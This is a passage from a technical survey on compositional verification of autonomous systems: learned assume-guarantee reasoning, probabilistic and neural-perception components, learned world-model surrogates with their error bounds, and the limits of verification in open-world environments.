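The argument works if each robot relies only on the other's past behaviour. If robot 1 obeys the rules at step k + 1 whenever robot 2 has obeyed them up to step k, and vice versa, then neither can be the first to break them. This reasoning fails for "eventually" properties. If each robot must eventually move but moves only after the other has moved, both will wait forever, even though neither violates the requirement at any particular step.

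*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) cites a proof that a large class of circular rules cannot be both sound and complete. If such a rule never proves a false property, there are true properties it cannot prove. Their own circular rule avoids this limit by using extra assumptions that do not appear in its conclusion, but the simple two-step rule was more effective overall in their experiments.

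### How a tool can learn the assumption

Engineers originally had to write assumptions by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this with L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an unknown automaton by asking questions. A model checker supplies the answers:

1. L* asks whether part 1 stays safe when its surroundings perform a particular sequence of actions. The model checker runs the sequence on part 1 and looks for a violation.
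2. L* builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far and proposes it as A.
3. The model checker tests part 1 under A. If it finds a violation, A allows too much, and L* uses the counterexample to revise it.
4. The model checker tests whether part 2 satisfies A. If it does, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool replays the offending sequence on part 1. If this causes a violation, the system has a real error. If not, A was too strict, and L* revises it.

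In one of their examples, a sender takes in a message, passes it on and waits for an acknowledgement. A receiver outputs the message and then acknowledges it. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. L* first generates the assumption that the receiver never outputs anything but may acknowledge at any time. The sender could then take in a second message before the first has come out, so the model checker rejects this assumption. The next assumption has two states and requires the receiver to output a message only after it arrives and acknowledge it only after outputting it. Both checks succeed, which completes the proof.

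Each proposal has more states than the one before, and none has more than the weakest assumption, which permits every environment in which part 1 is safe. So if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals.

*Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement* (Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou) replaces L* with a version of CEGAR that uses an abstraction of part 2 as the assumption A. Part 2 satisfies this assumption by construction, so only part 1 needs checking. These assumptions can be exponentially smaller than learned ones, because L* produces only deterministic automata. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) combines learning with predicate abstraction to handle parts with infinitely many states, but the loop may then never finish.

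### Gains and failures

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested their method on a component of the Mars Exploration Rovers' software, an arbiter that decides which of several users may use a shared resource. They checked that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time:

| Users | States in the largest assumption | Time, piece by piece | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
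| 3 | 8 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 14 | 91.8 s | out of memory |

The compositional check is slower for small systems, but each extra user adds only two states to the assumption.

This result depended on a narrow interface. In a simpler example with two clients and a server, the parts share eight actions, such as requesting, granting, denying and cancelling a reservation. L* learns an eight-state assumption using all eight actions, but a three-state one using only granting and cancelling, which are enough to prove that only one client uses the resource at a time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore start with the actions that the property mentions and add others only when a spurious counterexample requires them. Without this step, the rover assumption reached 501 states with three users, and the tool had not finished after 30 minutes.

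Narrowing the interface did not always help. For one property of a graphical user interface with three drawing components, the assumption grew to 114 states and the tool again ran out of time, whereas checking the whole system took less than a tenth of a second.

*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) reports more discouraging results from a study that tried every way of dividing a set of systems into two parts, with two different verifiers. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than an ordinary check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The rover result is therefore closer to a favourable case than a typical one. More recently, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to the search for inductive invariants.

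### Parts that behave randomly

When the parts behave randomly, A also has to account for part 2's probabilities. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, require A to match every move of part 2. If a move of part 2 can lead to several states, each with its own probability, A must have a move whose probabilities can be divided up and paired with those of part 2. Their tool finds A by abstraction refinement, which always finishes because part 2 has finitely many states. According to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), earlier attempts to learn probabilistic assumptions used either an incomplete rule or algorithms that might never finish.

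Komuravelli and colleagues added random failures to the rover arbiter. With four users, the system had 120,000 states, and checking it as a whole exceeded the two-hour time limit. The compositional check took 15 seconds and never needed an assumption with more than 11 states.

Checking a system piece by piece can take much longer than checking it whole. One system with a server and three unreliable clients had only 184 states, and an ordinary check took 15 seconds. When the tool treated each client as a separate part, the check took about 1,600 seconds, and its largest assumption had 125 states, as many as the three clients combined. One likely reason is that a part on its own can do many things that the rest of the system would prevent. In a related model, one part had 3,645 states by itself, while the complete system had 186.

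When two parts move at the same step, the method multiplies the probabilities of their moves. If a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 and a cart's brakes fail with probability 0.01, the method gives a probability of 0.001 that both happen. This is correct only if the two events are independent given the current state. If a wet floor causes both, the true probability can be much higher.

### Weakly coupled networks

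In a continuous system, each part's abstraction is slightly inaccurate, and its error affects the neighbouring parts. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have a model that would track the temperature to within 0.1 degrees if the other room's temperature were known exactly. In reality, a fraction g of the error about one room carries over to the other. If e is the largest error in either room, then

e ≤ 0.1 + g · e, so e ≤ 0.1 / (1 − g) when g < 1.

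The bound is 0.2 degrees with g = 0.5 and 1 degree with g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the argument gives no bound, because an error passed to the other room can come back no smaller. Control theorists call the requirement that g be less than 1 a small-gain condition. If the two rooms have different fractions, their product must be less than 1.

The number of neighbours matters too, because their contributions add up. A room in a large network with four neighbours and g = 0.2 for each has a bound of 0.5 degrees. With five neighbours, the fractions add up to 1 and there is no bound. Compositional abstraction therefore suits networks in which each part depends mainly on itself. It does not change the amount of computation needed to abstract each part, as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out.

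If the parts behave randomly, each error bound may hold only with some probability. Suppose each of 100 parts stays within its bound with probability at least 0.9999, even when its neighbours are at the limits of theirs. The chance that any part exceeds its bound is then at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Adding the probabilities is valid whether or not the failures are independent.

### Rooms joined by doors

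Some environments consist of parts that an agent visits one at a time. A building with ten rooms of 1,000 states each has only 10,000 states if nothing happens in the rooms the agent has left. Watanabe, Eberhart, Asada and Hasuo (2023) represent such models as string diagrams, in which each box is an MDP and each wire leads from an exit of one MDP to an entrance of another. A tool can analyse each box once and then combine the results.

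For example, suppose a robot in room A reaches room B with probability 0.99 and otherwise crashes. From room B, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8, returns to A with probability 0.195, and crashes with probability 0.005. The probability p of reaching the goal from A satisfies

p = 0.99 × (0.8 + 0.195p),

which gives p ≈ 0.981. This calculation needs only the probabilities of leaving by each door and ignores everything else inside the rooms. If the robot can choose its actions, the summary of a room must also include trade-offs, since the safest route to one door may differ from the safest route to another.

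Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this structure for a robot that has to avoid moving obstacles. They train a separate policy for each room and exit, estimate how often it succeeds, and let a planner choose among the policies. The error bounds on these estimates hold with high confidence rather than certainty. A standard learning algorithm trained on the whole building never found a policy that reached the target, while the combined controller usually reached it.

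The state recorded at each door must include everything that affects what happens next. If the robot's battery level matters in the next room and has ten possible values, each door needs ten separate states. If an obstacle can follow the robot through, the state must also include the obstacle's position.

### Replacing a neural network with a table of its errors

A camera and the neural network that interprets its images can also be treated as one part of a system. A perception contract is an assumption about this part, such as "the estimated position is never wrong by more than half a metre". If the rest of the system is safe under the contract and the network always satisfies it, the whole system is safe. But if the network sometimes violates the contract, the engineer has no measure of the risk.

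Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, replace the camera and neural network with a table of error probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. They divided distance into five ranges and heading into three, which gives 15 states, and added an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off. For each state, they counted how often the network gave each possible answer on a set of test images. These frequencies make up the table, so the size of the network no longer matters.

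They made separate tables for bright and dark images, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. For 20 steps in each kind of light, they calculated the probability of getting from every starting state to each of the other states, and the probability of an error on the way. The total risk over two such 20-step segments is the risk in the first, plus the sum, over every state where the first can end, of the probability of ending there times the risk in the second from that state.

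The table below gives the highest error probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the line and facing straight ahead with probability at least 0.9:

| Lighting | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row gives the result of an earlier method that put all the images into one table. This result is ten times the risk on a bright day and little more than half the risk in the dark. Real lighting affects many steps in a row, and a model that draws the lighting afresh at each step leaves this out.

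Calculating the summaries took 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them took almost no time. PRISM took 482 seconds to calculate the risks for 64 bright stretches in a row.

Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the lighting conditions. They look for a condition on the aircraft's probable position that every stretch preserves, as long as no error occurs. Each stretch can then assume this condition and guarantee it to the next. If the risk per stretch is at most ε, the risk over k stretches is at most

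1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For any mixture of bright and dark, they prove this with ε = 0.306. The resulting bound is sound but hardly useful, at 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five. With bright light only, they prove it with ε = 0.01, and the bound is about 0.10 for ten stretches. For a simulated race car on straight track, ε is 0 and the guarantee covers any distance. When the track also includes left and right turns in any order, ε rises to 0.74.

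Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact figures too seriously, because their models are coarse. The tables also come from limited data. In the bright images of an aircraft on the line, TaxiNet once mistook a heading to one side for a heading to the other, but it never made the reverse mistake in at least 239 images. The model therefore gives the reverse mistake a probability of 0, even though a mistake with a true probability of 1 percent would be absent from 239 images about 9 percent of the time.

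Another problem is that the model draws each error independently, given the lighting and the aircraft's state. Suppose a network is wrong on 10 percent of images and three wrong answers in a row cause an accident. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network is wrong on three particular images is 0.001. If a shadow on the ground causes all three errors, the probability can be as high as 0.1.

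Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, calculate how each object's pixels can change as it moves, combine these ranges into bounds on the whole image, and follow the bounds through the network. Their method doesn't use error frequencies, and its result covers every image their model allows. They tested it on simple simulated systems such as a swinging pendulum. Unlike a street, these scenes can be fully described by a few rotating and shifting shapes.

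### A street with pedestrians

Suppose a car drives past a person standing 1 metre from its path. The car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so at speed v it needs 0.3v + v²/16 metres to stop. We want to prove that the front of the car never hits the person.

If the only assumption in A is that people move at up to 2 metres per second, a person can be in the car's path half a second after starting to move. The car must then be able either to stop in time or to pass within that half second. It can always do one or the other only if its stopping distance, 0.3v + v²/16, is at most the 0.5v it travels in half a second, which limits it to 3.2 metres per second, or about 12 km/h. A stronger assumption, that nobody steps out when the car is less than one second away, raises the limit to 11.2 metres per second, or about 40 km/h.

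The stronger assumption makes the car practical, but nobody can prove that pedestrians satisfy it. An engineer can check the warehouse cart against A because its interlock has a known design. For pedestrians, the engineer has only observations of how often they have kept their distance.

Those observations may also depend on how the car behaves. Pedestrians may keep their distance because they expect drivers not to stop, and may step out sooner once they learn that this car always brakes. If the gap they leave shrinks from 1 second to 0.6, the safe speed falls from 40 to 17 km/h. The argument is then circular in the way described above. The repair based on past behaviour does not help, because nobody has shown that pedestrians will keep their distance at the next step if the car has behaved well so far.

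With ten pedestrians, the number of combinations to check depends on what the car can do. If it can only brake, we can check each person separately, treating the other nine only as extra reasons to brake. With 1,000 states for the car and a ten-state assumption for each person, the ten checks cover 10 × 1,000 × 10 = 10^5 combinations. If the car can also swerve, avoiding one person may mean hitting another. A check that includes all ten people has to cover 1,000 × 10^10 = 10^13 combinations.

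Pedestrians also react to each other. When one person steps out, others may follow without looking at the car, so an assumption about one person has to account for the rest of the group. Sometimes a summary such as the number of people already in the road is enough, and the interface stays small. But for a child running after a parent, the assumption also has to include who is in the road and where.

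Finally, weather can affect several sensors at once. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss a pedestrian 1 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person with probability 0.0001. If instead all the misses happen in heavy rain, which falls 5 percent of the time and makes each sensor miss one person in five, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, 20 times as high. Without any information about how the errors are related, the tightest sound upper bound is 0.01. An engineer can correct for the rain by adding it to the state, as Watson and colleagues did with lighting, but only after someone has recognised it as a common cause and collected data on it.

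## What has been verified when the environment model is itself learned?

Watson and colleagues replaced a camera and its neural network with a table of error rates. Other researchers keep the network and replace only the camera, with a learned surrogate that generates the images the camera would produce. When the laws of motion are unknown as well, a neural network can learn how the whole environment behaves and compress that behavior into an MDP small enough for a model checker. In each case the proof covers only the learned model.

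### An emergency brake behind a learned camera

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the speed v, up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. A controller then turns this estimate and the true speed into a brake command u between 0 and 1, and the state changes to

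d′ = d − 0.05v, v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. This is long enough for every run to end in a stop or a crash, because the car slows at 2.53 metres per second squared even without braking.

The surrogate takes a state and the height of the sun and produces a colour image. It has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues built it from operations that verifiers can bound tightly. The height of the sun only rescales and shifts colours, so the geometry of the scene depends on the state alone.

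The proof has to hold for every sun height from 0 to 90 degrees, and the height may change arbitrarily at each step. Choosing the lighting anew at each step hid part of the risk in the taxiing study, but it does no harm here because a worst-case proof covers every sequence of sun heights, including those in which the height stays constant.

Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and treated each cell as follows:

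1. Simulate thousands of runs with random starting points and sun heights. If any of them crashes, mark the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Otherwise, use bound propagation to compute a box around all the states the car could reach at each step. If the boxes are too large, split the cell into up to 36 pieces and try again.
3. If some pieces remain open, bound several steps together, so that less error builds up from one step to the next.
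4. If this fails too, work backwards from the crash to find all the states that could still lead to it, and try to show that the box at some intermediate step contains none of them.

The table compares the results with those of an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak:

| | Grayscale, earlier method | Grayscale, new method | Colour, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
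| Cells with a crash | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells left open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

Both grayscale results use the same surrogate, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. The earlier method left 38 percent of the cells unresolved. The new one resolved them all, and about 1,030 of its 1,043 GPU-hours went to those cells. The most productive step, working backwards from the crash, produced 3,774 of the 6,536 safety proofs. Step 3 settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helps so little.

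On colour images, they resolved almost 82 percent of the cells with their own surrogate. They had analysed only three of the 1,825 open cells. In the grayscale benchmark, the first 80 percent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the rest took 880. They expect the colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if it follows the same pattern.

The large number of cells with a crash is a poor measure of the controller, because no controller could prevent a crash from about 32 percent of the starting states. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v.

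The complete grayscale result is less informative than it looks, because the GAN's images score only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's frames, where 1 means identical. The proof also covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of the GAN's four noise inputs. These inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather conditions the proof covers. The colour surrogate scores 0.823, and its proof covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name, but its typical pixel error is still 12 percent of the full brightness range.

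The colour result also depends on a simplified distance estimator. The original benchmark's estimator uses attention layers, which calculate from the image itself how much weight to give to each part of it. They therefore multiply uncertain quantities by each other, and researchers have not yet found efficient bounds for them. Akinwande and colleagues used convolutional layers instead, which apply the same fixed weights all over the image. They then compared three estimators on the same block of cells, with a budget of about 10 GPU-hours each:

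| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate estimator, which a manufacturer would presumably want in the car, is by far the hardest to verify.

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They measured the surrogate's average accuracy on simulated frames, but extending the proof to a real car would require a limit on the surrogate's largest error. They also do not claim that their bounds remain valid despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

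### One image per state

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, simplify the surrogate further, with one that has no noise or lighting input and produces exactly one 96 by 96 pixel grayscale image for each state. They argue that meaningless noise inputs make the verifier account for images that no camera would produce. With the same verifier, their surrogate gave bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN.

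They tested it on a braking car and three standard control problems, all over 20 steps. Their training method concentrates on the parts of the image that affect the controller. They cover one patch at a time, record how much the controller's action changes, and give the most influential pixels the most weight. They also penalise any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. When this second penalty had 1,000 times its usual weight, the simulated runs stayed close to the real ones, but the images became much less accurate. The surrogate then fits one particular controller instead of the camera, so it would be of little use for checking another controller.

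The images were also the main source of looseness. On average, the surrogate and the controller accounted for 67 to 78 percent of the excess width of the reachable sets, and the equations of motion for the rest. When a cell is too large to verify, the tool therefore tries to split it along the dimension that would most reduce the uncertainty in the images. It halves the cell along each dimension in turn, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and picks the dimension for which the controller's actions in the two runs differ most.

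In one of the tests, a moving cart has to balance a pole. A single image does not show the cart's velocity, so a rule based on the controller's response to the current image never splits the range of velocities. That rule left 86 percent of the starting states open after 800 seconds. The new rule left 8 percent open, because velocity affects where the cart appears in later images.

In the braking-car test, even the new rule left 56 percent of the starting states unresolved. The test covered only two seconds of driving, from starting distances between 6 and 8 metres, but it had four dimensions because brake strength and the car's natural deceleration were also uncertain.

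A surrogate that produces only one image per state is easier to verify, but the proof covers only one kind of lighting, so I would not rely on it in other lighting, such as at dusk.

Akinwande and colleagues' use of the sun's height seems a better compromise, since it keeps some variation and gives that variation a physical meaning. Geng and colleagues likewise claim guarantees only for the surrogate system, and leave the transfer of certificates to the real system for future work. In their braking test, the surrogate's runs deviated from the real ones by an average of 4.45 percent of each state variable's range.

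### Compressing experience into a small MDP

Both braking studies rely on known equations of motion. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, do without them. They start with an agent that has learned a task by trial and error in an environment they can only simulate, and compress its experience into a latent MDP, whose states are short strings of bits:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the tool records what happens.
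2. An encoder turns each state into a string of 9 to 14 bits. Some of these bits directly record facts such as "unsafe", so the encoding cannot hide a failure.
3. Another network learns the probability of each possible next string, given the current string and the action.
4. A new policy, which sees only the bit strings, learns to imitate the agent.
5. A model checker calculates how likely this new policy is to fail in the latent MDP.

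The guarantees apply to the new policy, not to the original agent.

To measure how well the latent MDP matches the environment, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. For example, if the warehouse model also recorded the colour of the box but nothing depended on it, states that differed only in colour would be bisimilar. Merging them would not change the rewards or the probability of reaching each group.

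Learned probabilities are never exactly right, so the method needs a measure of how far two states are from being bisimilar. This measure, the bisimulation distance, is the largest difference between the two states' values for any property in a broad family. The values are discounted, so an event after t steps has weight γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.37.

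This distance is usually too hard to compute, but the error of a single step limits it. Let L be the average distance between the latent MDP's prediction for the next bit string and the true distribution of that string. The method uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around. If every move between different strings costs 1, this is the total variation distance, the share of the probability that has to move. Leaving rewards aside, the average bisimulation distance between a state and its bit string is then at most

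γL / (1 − γ).

The tool estimates L by running the policy in the environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true L is no higher than the estimate plus a small tolerance, which is a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. Delgrange and colleagues show in their later study of rooms joined by doors that ln(1/δ)/(2 × tolerance²) steps are enough for this bound, or about 15,000 steps for δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01.

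The 2023 study reports these results for γ = 0.99:

| Task | Dimensions | Latent states | PAC bound on L | Discounted failure probability in the latent MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| Driving up a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 |

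A model checker can easily handle MDPs of this size, but the error bounds are far too loose. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies L by 99, which gives bounds between 13 and 64 for these tasks. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, these bounds give no information about how often the policies fail in the real environment.

The true errors may be much smaller, because the 2024 method of estimating L is pessimistic. The estimate is 1 minus the average probability that the latent MDP assigned to the string that came next. If the environment tosses a fair coin and the latent MDP correctly assigns probability 0.5 to each outcome, the estimate is 0.5 even though the true error is 0. The estimates for the four room policies, between 0.48 and 0.78, therefore mix real errors with ordinary randomness.

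However, direct comparison shows that some of the errors were real. In a building with nine rooms, where the robot had three lives, the latent model predicted a discounted success value of 0.43, but the value observed in the simulator was 0.01. The robot reached its target in 70 percent of the runs, so most of the gap arises because the latent model has the robot arriving much sooner than it does. In the other four tests, the prediction was between 1.8 and about 760 times the observed value. Delgrange and colleagues call the predicted and observed values close, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

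Combining rooms into a full building causes a further problem because the robot may enter a room at different places than it did in training, or with obstacles in different positions. The theorem accounts for this with a factor that can be as large as r^|S|, where r is the largest ratio between the entry probabilities in training and in use, and |S| is the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.01 and 1,000 states, the factor can already reach about 21,000.

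Later work extends latent models. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) covers agents that cannot observe the full state, but its method needs access to the true state during training, which is available in a simulator but not on a real street. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) defines bisimulation for skills that last several steps instead of for single actions, which might reduce the number of predictions in which errors can build up. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for making world models verifiable from the start.

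### How model error grows with the horizon

In the formula for latent MDPs, 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon: with γ = 0.99, roughly the first 100 steps count. A similar bound holds for a fixed horizon of H steps if, for every state and action, the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance of ε of the real one.

Run the model and the environment side by side from the same state. As long as the two runs agree, the policy takes the same action in both, and we can draw the two next states together so that they differ with probability at most ε. The runs therefore still agree after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and the probability that they have separated is at most

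1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

An event such as a crash can happen in one run and not the other only if the two runs have separated, so the model's error changes the probability of any event within H steps by at most Hε. This is the reasoning behind the factor (1 − ε)^n in the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

The braking study has H = 238, so keeping the change below 0.01 requires an ε of about 0.00004, or one wrong prediction in 24,000 steps. The PAC bounds in the table above are 3,000 to 15,000 times as high. For an hour of driving at 20 steps per second, ε would have to be about 0.00000014.

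Without further information, this bound can hardly be improved. If the model says that a crash is impossible and the real car crashes with probability ε at every step, the model's probability of a crash within H steps is too low by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H. But many model errors are harmless, and an engineer who can prove that the car recovers from most of them can get a much better bound.

Such a small ε is also difficult to measure. By the sampling rule above, a tolerance of 0.00004 with 95 percent confidence requires about 850 million steps, or 16 months of continuous driving at 20 steps per second. A sharper statistical test could need far fewer steps if the model almost never made a mistake. More data would not be enough for the pessimistic estimate of L, because randomness in the environment keeps that estimate high even when the model is perfect.

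The measured L is also an average over the states the policy visits, whereas ε has to hold everywhere. An average of 0.001 could mean the model is slightly wrong all the time or completely wrong in one state out of a thousand. A new policy might visit that state far more often.

Total variation is a poor measure for the braking surrogates, because it reaches its maximum of 1 even if the real car ends up only a millimetre from where the model puts it. It makes more sense to bound how far the real and modelled runs can drift apart. A constant error of 0.01 in the brake command changes the deceleration by 0.054 metres per second squared, which adds up to 0.43 metres over a four-second stop. If someone proved that the surrogate never causes a larger error than this, a safety proof with half a metre to spare would also hold for the real car. Neither braking study proves such a limit.

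In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify individual transitions rather than requiring accuracy everywhere. They infer the probability an agent implicitly assigns to a transition from its choices between specially constructed goals, each of which requires up to n repetitions of that transition. If the agent always chooses optimally, the error in the inferred probability is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). Getting this bound below 0.00004 would take goals with about 12,000 repetitions. The method assumes a finite environment, and its certification algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's model of a known environment but not of an unknown one.

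### The gap to current world models

Developers of large world models rarely try to prove error bounds. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) observes that they judge their models by the accuracy of predicted sequences, the reward an agent earns and the quality of the images. By contrast, engineers who simplify physical equations by hand have long published bounds on the resulting error. The paper considers conformal methods the most promising way to get error bounds for learned world models. These methods use past prediction errors to put a margin around each new prediction. The true outcome falls within that margin with a chosen probability as long as new situations resemble the old ones, so the guarantee is weakest when an agent does something new.

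The models are also far larger than anything in the verification studies. Google DeepMind's Genie, published in early 2024, had 11 billion parameters, almost 400,000 times as many as the colour surrogate for the braking car. Its successor Genie 3, from August 2025, generates video at 24 frames per second, with 900 times as many pixels per frame as the braking images, and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes. Three minutes of this video contain 4,320 frames, so the bound Hε would require an ε of about 0.000002. DreamerV2, a world model from 2021 that learned to play Atari games, describes each moment with 32 latent variables that each have 32 possible values. This allows about 10^48 combinations, compared with 16,384 in the largest latent MDP above, and the model also has a memory of continuous numbers.

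Errors that build up over many steps also cause failures in practice. *INTACT* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm, trained only in simulation, had to find and press a bell. LeWM, a world model that planned several steps ahead without taking a new image, almost never succeeded because its errors accumulated. A system that took a new image after each short sequence of actions succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts.

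The number of dimensions is another obstacle. The braking study used 100 cells along each of two dimensions, and the same resolution in six dimensions would require 100^6 = 10^12 cells. At the grayscale benchmark's average of 0.1 GPU-hours per cell, a million GPUs would need about 12 years.

This is only an illustration, because refinement can keep cells large where the car is far from danger and needs few splits along a dimension that hardly affects the outcome. In Geng and colleagues' four-dimensional tests, the smallest permitted cells were 1/64 of the range along each dimension, so a full grid would have had 16.8 million cells. Their tool settled 92 percent of the starting states for the cart with the pole in fewer than 12,000 calls to the verifier, but only 44 percent for the braking car in about 13,000 calls.

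## What breaks when the environment is open?

Even if a verifier had enough computing power to check every cell of the braking car's state space, its proof would not cover a deer that runs onto the road, because neither the image generator nor the equations of motion include one. A public street is an open world, meaning that nobody fully knows its relevant objects, variables and behaviours when building the model.

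### What makes a world open

A model covers an environment if every real situation w has a description h(w) among the model's states, and the model allows a move from h(w) to h(w′) whenever the environment can go from w to w′. A sound abstraction meets the same two conditions, with a concrete model in place of the real environment. Engineers can establish both conditions in advance in a closed world, because they have a complete list of the possible situations or a rule that generates them. In an open world, they would have to compare the model with situations that nobody has described.

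An environment can be difficult in other ways and still be closed:

| Environment | Difficulty | What the modeller knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten warehouse robots | 10^30 states | Every position each robot can take |
| The doubling map | Infinitely many states | The exact rule |
| A card game | Hidden cards | All 52 cards and the rules |
| A drone in gusty wind | Uncertain probabilities | Every cell it could enter next |
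| A public street | Unlisted objects and behaviours | Only some of what can happen |

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that closed systems can be complex but only open-ended ones allow true novelty. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) formally defines a novelty as a collection of entities, predicates, states and operators that the agent's existing knowledge does not contain. If someone drives a forklift into the six-cell warehouse, the forklift is a new entity, "the forklift is loaded" is a new predicate, every state with a forklift in it is new, and "the forklift lifts the box" is a new operator.

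The American defence research agency DARPA uses a broader definition of novelty in its programme on open-world AI. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the definition covers any situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. Even the familiar cart would be a novelty if it left cell 5 at a time the model rules out.

A simulator that draws surprises at random from a list is still closed, however long the list. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) argues that any set of worlds and changes that someone can enumerate is closed by definition. An agent inside the simulator may be surprised, but the simulator's designers can look up everything that could happen.

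Whether a world is open also depends on the property being checked. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so engineers can show that a model covers everything relevant to whether the sum is right. If they also care about the chip's timing or how it behaves in the heat, they need a larger model, which may have gaps.

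### Why refinement can converge on the wrong thing

The case against relying on abstraction refinement in an open world has three premises:

1. A safety proof carries over from a model to the world only if the model covers the relevant real behaviour or someone has bounded its error.
2. Refinement decides whether a counterexample is spurious by replaying it on a concrete model.
3. An open world supplies data but no complete concrete model.

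If these are true, refinement can converge on a learned model without converging on the world.

Suppose the warehouse has no interlock, but the cart's operator happens to leave it in cell 5 whenever the robot is in cell 1 or 2. A tool learns a model from a month of logs, and in this model the cart never crosses at those times. The tool starts with a coarse abstraction in which the cart may cross at any time, and finds the collision (1, 2), (1, 5), (2, 2). It replays the collision on the learned model, which lacks the cart's move, and so classifies it as spurious. It then refines the abstraction and proves that the robot is safe. The next month a new operator moves the cart as the robot sets off, causing the same collision that refinement had removed from the abstraction.

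### How much does a model have to cover?

A model can leave out most of what happens and still support a valid conclusion about the world. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out how little detail is enough for one kind of proof. Its system, AWM, plays games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without being told their rules or goals. It learns rules by playing, writes them as code, and uses the proof checker Lean to prove what is possible under them.

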